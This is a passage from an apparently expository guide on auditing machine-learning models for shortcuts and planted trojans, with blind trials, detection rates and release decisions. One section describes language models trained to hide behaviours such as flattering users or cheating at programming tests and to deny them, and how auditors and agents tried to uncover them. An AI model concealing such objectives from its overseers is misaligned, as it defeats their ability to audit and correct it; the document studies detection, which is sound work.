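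The main task was to detect effusion, or fluid around the lungs, in chest X-rays. Brown and colleagues also dropped some training examples to create one dataset with a larger age difference between patients with and without effusion, and another with almost none. They further tested the method on a skin-disease classifier's predictions of acne.

| Task and training data | Age difference between classes | Correlation | p-value |
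|---|---|---|---|
| Effusion, original | 3.1 years | −0.22 | 0.016 |
| Effusion, biased | 11.2 years | −0.67 | < 0.001 |
| Effusion, balanced | Close to 0 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Acne | 18.6 years | −0.18 | 0.075 |

The effusion results followed the strength of the association, as they should if the test works. They also confirm that a probe can't replace the test. Among models that encoded age about equally well, with errors of 8.5 to 9.5 years, the average separation was 0.0016 after balanced training and 0.0384 after biased training. These correspond to changes in the odds by factors of about 1.02 and 1.47 per decade of age.

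The method also detected reliance on race in a classifier for enlarged hearts. The correlation was 0.47, positive because the researchers measured encoding by accuracy instead of error. Some of the alternative models had smaller gaps between Black and white patients and diagnosed as well as the original.

Acne had the largest age difference, and the model did much worse on older patients, but Brown and colleagues conclude that this gap didn't appear to come from a shortcut. Their test did not confirm that the model relied on age, but it did not rule it out either. The acne correlation of −0.18 is close to the −0.22 that counted as a shortcut for effusion, and its 95% interval runs from roughly −0.36 to +0.02.

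The test has other limits. It shows whether a training procedure tends to produce reliance, but not how much of the gap in the model the developer plans to release comes from that reliance. The auditor needs the training data, age labels and enough computing power to train many models. Weakening the encoding of age lowered diagnostic performance somewhat on the original data, so it may also have removed useful information. Brown and colleagues therefore advise against using worst-group accuracy as the fairness measure, since it can fall just because the whole model got worse.

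### When the group labels are missing

Often nobody has recorded which examples contain the signal. For an audit, the simplest solution is to label the test set by hand, where a few hundred examples per group may be enough. An automatic detector can replace hand labeling, but its mistakes can hide a gap between groups. Suppose a tag detector is wrong on 10% of the horses in the table, independently of the horse classifier's mistakes. It will label about 70 horses as untagged, of which 47.5 on average have tags. Measured accuracy on this "untagged" group will be about 84%, although the true figure is 60%. Checking by hand the horses labeled as untagged would remove most of this error.

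Group labels also cover only the attributes that someone chose to record. A toxicity classifier could do well on all 16 CivilComments groups and still mistake a regional dialect for abuse. Ravuru and Srivastava address part of this problem by using their confirmed text patterns as groups. Retraining a classifier's last layer on data balanced by these patterns gave a worst-group accuracy of 70.1% on CivilComments, the same as with hand-labelled identities. Measuring that accuracy still required identity labels in the test set.

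Developers can also infer the groups from a first model's errors. In *Just Train Twice* (2021), the best-known example, they train an ordinary model briefly, treat the training examples it gets wrong as a stand-in for the minority groups, and give those examples more weight when they train a second model. If the first model relies on the background, most of the birds it misclassifies should be those on the unusual background.

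The inferred group can be a poor match for the real one. In the horse table, the classifier makes 72 errors, but only 15 are on untagged horses or tagged non-horses. The error set therefore leaves out 35 of the 50 images in those groups, and 79% of the images it contains are from other groups. Sagawa and colleagues' Waterbirds results show the same problem on a real model. After one pass through the training data, an ordinary ResNet-50 misclassified 52 of the 56 waterbirds on land. But it made about 660 errors in total, and the training set has only about 240 birds on unusual backgrounds, so at least 64% of the errors must have been on birds with their usual background.

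Training for longer doesn't help, because the model eventually fits nearly every training example and leaves almost no errors to use. Developers usually need some examples with true group labels to decide when to stop training. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) separates methods that need these labels only for validation from those that also need them for training. When Mussard and colleagues compared repair methods on their image datasets, *Just Train Twice* never did significantly better than ordinary training.

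Inferred groups are even less suitable for measuring damage. If the auditor defines a group as the examples a model got wrong, that model's accuracy on the group is zero, whatever caused the errors. As with slice discovery, the auditor has to name what the examples share and measure accuracy on new ones. An error set also doesn't specify a signal to edit, so the auditor can't directly check whether removing the signal would correct the mistakes.

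## Measuring how often an audit finds a planted signal, and deciding on release

If an audit finds nothing, the model may be sound or the auditors may have missed something. Auditors can estimate their miss rate by auditing models in which a colleague has planted a signal.

### How to run a blind trial

1. Train copies of the model on data with a planted signal at several strengths. In the horse example, some copies could see the tag on 99% of horse pictures and 1% of the others, some on 90% and 10%, and some on 70% and 30%.
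2. Train clean copies on data where the tag is equally common in both classes. The tag still has to appear, because attribution maps can highlight a mark that the model ignores, and a trial without such marks would never provoke that false alarm.
3. Add and remove the tag to measure how much each copy relies on it. A copy that never learned the signal shouldn't count as a miss.
4. Shuffle the copies and give them to auditors who don't know what the signal is or how many copies have it. The auditors get the same access and time as in a real audit.
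5. Compare their reports with the key, which someone outside the audit has kept.

The organisers should decide beforehand what counts as a find. They should accept "the model uses a mark in the lower left corner to recognise horses" but reject "the model seems unreliable on horses" as too vague. Hints also affect how hard a signal is to find. *Trojan horse hunt in deep forecasting models* (2026) describes a competition in which participants had to reconstruct triggers hidden in 45 forecasting models, but the competition's organisers had told them the size of the trigger and roughly what it did.

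These are made-up results for a trial with 80 copies:

| Copies | Number | Reported as relying on the tag |
|---|---|---|
| Tag on 99% of horses | 20 | 20 |
| Tag on 90% of horses | 20 | 15 |
| Tag on 70% of horses | 20 | 6 |
| Clean | 20 | 4 |

The *detection rate* is the share of reliant copies that the auditors catch, and the *false alarm rate* is the share of clean copies they wrongly report. Pooling the three signal strengths gives a detection rate of 68%, which is not close to the rate at any single strength. For the weakest signal, the auditors caught 30% of reliant copies, not much more than their false alarm rate of 20%.

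The auditors may also report a signal that nobody planted. This finding may be correct, because a clean copy can pick up real faults from its data. The organisers should test the claim with edits before scoring it.

### What 20 out of 20 proves

The auditors found the strongest signal in all 20 copies, but their miss rate for it may not be zero. If they miss a share m of such copies in the long run, the chance of finding 20 in a row is (1 − m)²⁰. The 95% upper limit is the value of m that makes this chance 5%:

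$$(1-m)^{20} = 0.05, \qquad m = 1 - 0.05^{1/20} \approx 0.139$$

So the miss rate could still be as high as 14%. Dividing 3 by the number of copies approximates this limit, giving 15% here. Lowering the limit to 5% would take 59 finds without a miss, and lowering it to 1% would take 299. The same limits apply to false alarms, so an audit that raises none on 20 clean copies could still have a false alarm rate as high as 14%.

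The calculation assumes independent copies. Testing auditors on 20 copies with the same tag measures how well they find that tag, but gives little evidence of how well they would find a blurred background or a scanner's contrast. If the budget allows only 20 copies, planting many different signals is probably better than repeating one.

### Trials with planted signals in sound and sensor data

In *Gradient-based Model Shortcut Detection for Time Series Classification*, Ibarra, Cantu and colleagues (2025) measured both rates for an automatic detector. They took 40 datasets of measurements over time, such as heart traces and robot sensor readings, and added a spike to the first time point of every training example in one class. The spike clearly harmed the model on 24 datasets, in one case reducing test accuracy from 90% to 49%.

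The detector computes how strongly each time point t affects the model's loss, using the gradient averaged over all examples of a class c. Calling the absolute value of this average δ, the score is

$$\text{score}(c) = \frac{\max_t \delta_{t,c}}{\sum_t \delta_{t,c}}$$

A high score means a single time point dominates. With a threshold of 0.15, the detector flagged 19 of the 24 reliant models (79%) and none of the 24 clean ones. The 95% Wilson interval for the detection rate runs from 60% to 91%, and the false alarm rate could be as high as 12%.

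Ibarra and colleagues do not report testing the threshold on separate data, and the result is sensitive to the threshold chosen. One clean model scored 0.146, and with a threshold of 0.10 the published scores would give 22 detections and 2 false alarms. That model came from the dataset with the shortest recordings, which have only 24 time points. A perfectly even spread gives a score of 0.042 at that length but 0.001 with 900 time points, so a single threshold for all lengths is hard to justify.

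The planted signal was also easy to detect, because it was a single point and the detector looks for reliance on single points. The test left out 16 datasets that would have been useful controls. Their training data contained the spike, but the models showed no clear effect from it, so testing those models could have shown whether the detector responds to reliance or just to the spike's presence.

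Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026), in *Uncovering Shortcut Learning in Audio Classifiers by Discovering Recurring Concepts*, used naturally occurring signals. They trained sound classifiers on clips where the target sound came with a second sound: applause with laughter, dogs with clocks, birds with wind, cars with male speech, and liquids with female speech. For each pair, they also trained a clean classifier on clips without the second sound.

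Four of the five pairs produced a shortcut. For liquids, recall (averaged over the target and all other clips) fell from 0.847 to 0.579 without the speech. The dog classifier did equally well without clocks, so counting it as a missed shortcut would have been wrong.

The method masks short stretches of a clip to find the ones that affect the classifier's output. Six audio-language models describe those stretches, and a language model extracts the concepts that recur across 30 clips. A concept is kept if at least three of the six models support it. This produced "laughter", "male speech" and "speaking" for three of the reliant classifiers. For birds it produced only "continuous sound", and a person would have to listen to the clips to recognise wind. The method therefore clearly found the signal in three of four cases, or 75%, with an interval from 30% to 95%.

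None of the concepts listed for the clean classifiers included the sound paired with the target. But the list for the clean applause classifier included "beep", "explosion" and "crowd noise", and 21 of the 30 applause clips had crowd-related tags. The researchers count this as finding further shortcuts, but they didn't remove the crowd noise to see whether the output changed, so it could equally be a false alarm.

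### Varying the strength of the signal

Bacha and George (2025), in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, trained 17 versions of a small network to tell dogs, ships and cars apart, with a coloured patch on 0% to 100% of the dog pictures, depending on the version. Their method finds the training images that most affected a given prediction, then maps which pixels of those images mattered. As the share of patched dogs increased, more of the highest-scoring pixels fell on the patch.

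The experiment had no threshold for what counts as a find, so it gives no detection rate or false alarm rate. But it shows why a check for reliance should both add the patch to other images and remove it from dogs. As the share of training dogs with a patch rose, the network soon began to label patched ships as dogs, but it kept recognising unpatched dogs until nearly all the training dogs had a patch. If the organisers of a trial only removed the patch, they would mistake many copies of the network that rely on it for clean ones.

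The method may also help detect signals that are absent from the test image, where ordinary maps do badly. In another experiment, Bacha and George put a red square on training images of sheep, and the network then mistook a sheep without a square for a cow. An ordinary attribution map of that test image highlighted the sheep, but the map of the most influential training image highlighted the square. This is a single example, and the method needs the training data.

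### Whether people can name a planted fault

In security research, a *trojan* is a deliberately planted link between a trigger in the input and a wrong output. In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) planted 12 trojans in an ImageNet classifier. Four triggers were small pictures, such as a smiley, pasted onto a photograph. Four were styles, such as wood grain, applied to the whole photograph, and four were ordinary objects, such as a fork, already in the scene.

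They tested nine tools that generate or select images to show what drives the model towards a class. A thousand participants were split into groups of 100, and each group saw the results from either one tool or all nine. Participants then picked the trigger from eight options. With the best single tool, they chose correctly 49% of the time on average. After the same correction for lucky guesses as in the earlier scan example, only about 42% recognised the trigger. No tool worked for triggers that were styles.

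The survey contained no clean models, and every question had a correct answer, so we can't estimate a false alarm rate from it. A real auditor also has no list of eight options to choose from.

*The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) describes a follow-up that was closer to a blind audit. Contestants tried to identify four secret objects that acted as triggers in the same classifier. Five entries made 20 guesses, 15 of them correct, and two entries identified all four objects (a spoon, a carrot, a chair and a potted plant). Both of these entries compared the faulty network with a clean one, which an auditor of a new model rarely has. The contestants also knew that there were four trojans to find.

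### Hidden behaviours in language models

Researchers have run similar trials with language models trained to have a hidden behaviour and not to admit it. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes one by Marks and colleagues (2025), in which several teams identified a model's hidden objective but relied heavily on samples of its training data. The team without the data failed. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) report in *AuditBench* that three of the four teams succeeded. For their own trial, they built 56 models with 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user or favouring one country's interests, and had an AI agent investigate each model and submit ten guesses. With ordinary chat, one of the ten was right in 35.5% of runs. The best tool, which had a second model write many text openings for the audited model to continue, raised this to 58.0%. Access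 to the model's internal activations raised success from 40.2% to 46.9% on one of the easier groups of models, but lowered it by about four points on models with the stronger training against confessing. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) also reports that tools using internal activations did better than plain questioning but worse than the best prompting methods. AuditBench has no clean models, so it does not measure how often the agent would report a hidden behaviour in a model without one.

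The agent often failed to use good evidence. In an audit of a model that cheated at programming tests, one tool pointed to features for competitive programming problems, but the agent still asked generic questions about puzzles. A trial should therefore test the tools together with the people or agents who will use them in the audit.

### Why the rates may not carry over to natural signals

A signal seems hardest to find when it covers the whole input and has no simple name. In the study by Casper and colleagues, the styles changed the classifier's output in 82% to 100% of pictures, yet no tool helped people find them. The four secret objects changed it in only 18% to 40% of pictures, but contestants guessed correctly 15 times out of 20. Casper and colleagues warn that real faults may be harder to find than planted trojans, which tend to be unusually strong associations, but these results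 suggest that weakness isn't the main reason a signal is hard to find.

Many natural signals are easy for an auditor to miss. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes a US intelligence research programme on detecting trojans. The programme found that models nobody has tampered with often learn shortcuts that work much like planted triggers, and the report calls these shortcuts "natural trojans". In one exploratory analysis, a clean classifier performed very differently on pictures of military facilities taken between 8 and 9 o'clock. An auditor could study those pictures for a long time without considering the hour they were taken.

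The way researchers plant a fault can also make it easier to find. Sheshadri and colleagues note that brief extra training on one behaviour changes a small, readable part of the model, and that a behaviour that emerged more diffusely may be harder to find. In the experiments on secret knowledge, one way of planting a secret made the tools that examine the model's internals unrealistically effective. Planting only one signal per trial also avoids the confusion that several can cause, as they did in Plumb and colleagues' tests of slice discovery.

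The low success rates on language models may be too pessimistic for accidental faults, because the models in these trials were trained in concealment, while a horse classifier that relies on a tag does nothing to hide it. But I expect the published rates for image classifiers with a neat patch in the corner to be too optimistic.

Organisers can make a trial more realistic by planting signals that auditors have already found in the same field, such as a scanner's contrast or a hospital's compression settings. They should make some of the signals faint, and plant two or three in some copies. A detection rate measured in one field may not hold in another, since Reese and colleagues report that methods developed for images often failed on language.

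### What a clean result is worth

Suppose that one model in five has a harmful reliance. The audit detects 60% of these and falsely flags 30% of the others. For 1,000 models, this gives:

| | Harmful reliance | No harmful reliance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 120 | 240 | 360 |
| Clean result | 80 | 560 | 640 |
| Total | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

Of the 640 models with a clean result, 80 are harmful, so a clean result lowers the chance of harm from 20% to 12.5%. Of the 360 with an alarm, 120 (33%) are harmful, so two alarms in three are false.

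The effect is easier to follow in odds. Before the audit, the odds of harm are 1 to 4. A clean result multiplies them by the miss rate divided by the share of sound models that pass:

$$\frac{1}{4} \times \frac{1-0.6}{1-0.3} = \frac{1}{7}$$

An alarm multiplies the odds that the model is harmful by 0.6/0.3, or 2. If an audit flagged harmful and sound models equally often, the odds would be multiplied by 1 whether or not it raised an alarm, so the result would carry no information, however many methods the auditors had used.

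Using edits to confirm alarms makes them more trustworthy but can't recover anything the search missed. If edits confirm 90% of the true alarms and 5% of the false ones, 120 alarms remain, and 108 of them (90%) are right. The chance of harm among the other 880 models falls to 10.5%, because that group now includes 228 sound models whose false alarms weren't confirmed. But the number of harmful models that pass rises from 80 to 92, because the edits fail to confirm 12 true alarms.

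The one-in-five figure can't come from the trial, because the organisers chose how many copies would have a planted signal. Past audits of similar models can help, but their results include only the faults that auditors found. If audits with a 60% detection rate found a real harmful reliance in 12% of models, the true share was probably nearer 20%. The detection rate is also uncertain. Even auditors who found 20 of 20 planted signals could have a miss rate of 14%. A clean result from them could then still leave a 3.4% chance of harm, even if they raised no false alarms.

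Whether 12.5% is acceptable depends on the stakes. At odds of 1 to 7, releasing the model is worthwhile on average only if the damage from a harmful release is less than seven times the benefit of a sound one. That could be true of an app that sorts holiday photographs, but it's very unlikely for a model that decides which patients see a doctor.

### The order of the methods

With the training data, full access to the model and a few weeks, a sensible order is:

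1. Trace where the data came from, test candidate signals against the label, and train classifiers on parts of the input that shouldn't be enough.
2. Edit the strongest candidates in or out of real inputs.
3. Read through the model's errors, then cluster attribution maps and search internal features for signals missing from the list. Test any new candidates with edits.
4. For each confirmed signal, measure accuracy by group and on a stress-test set. Add data from a place the model has never seen.
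5. Run the whole procedure on planted and clean copies. The copies take time to train, so someone should start on them in the first week.

It helps to include the real model among the copies, so that the auditors examine it exactly as they examined the others.

Buyers of a model often have no access to its training data. They should ask for it, given how much it helped the teams in the hidden-objective trial. If the developer refuses, the auditor can list the signals that are common in the model's field and collect new examples to edit. An auditor who can only query the model can still edit inputs, run stress tests and test with the evidence withheld, but cannot use attribution methods that need the model's gradients.

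If I had only one day, I would spend the morning on the list of errors and the history of the data, and the afternoon on a few dozen edits for each of the three or four most plausible signals. That would leave no time to search for unknown signals, and I would have to state this in the written result.

### What the written audit should record

A reader should be able to work out from the record what the auditors could have missed. At a minimum it needs:

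- the exact version of the model, its preprocessing and the data, and the use that the developer has in mind
- who did the audit, how long they had, what access they had, and what the developer had already told them
- every candidate signal, including those the auditors dropped and why
- for each signal tested, the edit, the number of pairs, the size of the effect with its interval, and the minimum effect chosen beforehand
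- the accuracy and size of each group
- searches that found nothing, with their settings
- the results of the blind trial as counts, for each type and strength of signal

A useful entry might read: "We pasted the photographer's tag onto 200 pictures of cars. The output changed to 'horse' in 31 (16%, 95% interval 11% to 21%)." An entry of "no significant tag bias" is useless without the number of pictures tested, because a test on ten pictures would miss most moderate effects.

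Auditors should give each signal one of three verdicts: confirmed, ruled out above a stated size, or undecided. They will feel pressure to record undecided signals as "no problem found". For each undecided signal, they should include an estimate of how many more examples they would need to confirm it or rule it out.

### Retraining, restricting use or keeping watch

Developers should retrain when the audit confirms that the model relies on a signal that is likely to change after deployment, and the resulting errors are too frequent or too serious. For the horse classifier with 60% accuracy on untagged horses, the decision depends on how many future pictures will lack a tag. If the developer doesn't know, planning for 60% accuracy is safer.

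Restricting use can work if someone can recognise the unsafe inputs before they reach the model. A speech detector that fails on one telephone codec could reject calls that use that codec. But the model must still be useful under the restriction. A collapsed-lung detector that relies on chest drains would be safest on patients who already have a drain, but it would add little there because their doctors already know about the collapsed lung.

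Monitoring after release suits signals whose effect is small or uncertain, where mistakes are easy to reverse and the correct answers arrive soon. The developer can track how often the signal appears, measure accuracy with and without it, and repeat the edits on recent inputs. If correct answers take years, as they may in medicine, only the signal's frequency gives much early warning, and only for signals already on the list. Reese and colleagues recommend continuous monitoring in addition to testing before deployment, because no single safeguard is sufficient.

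### Auditing a corrected model

An audit of a model no longer applies once the model is retrained, even if the retraining was meant to correct a fault. Retraining can replace one unintended signal with another, especially when either is enough for the task, as with the tag and the riding hurdle. Removing a fault from an existing model is no safer. Reese and colleagues call complete removal of trojans an unsolved problem, because a repair can reduce the threat without giving any certainty that the model is clean.

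The new audit also needs new test examples, because the developers may have trained the model on edits like the old ones. The model could then have learned to ignore that particular tag but still respond to a slightly different one.

The old detection rate may not apply either, because a repair often weakens reliance without removing it. In the made-up trial, the auditors caught 30% of the copies with the weakest signal and falsely flagged 20% of the clean ones. At those rates, a clean result lowers a 20% chance of harm only to 18%. The developers can test how well auditors detect what a repair leaves behind by applying the same repair to some of the planted copies, measuring the remaining reliance, and mixing those copies into the next trial.
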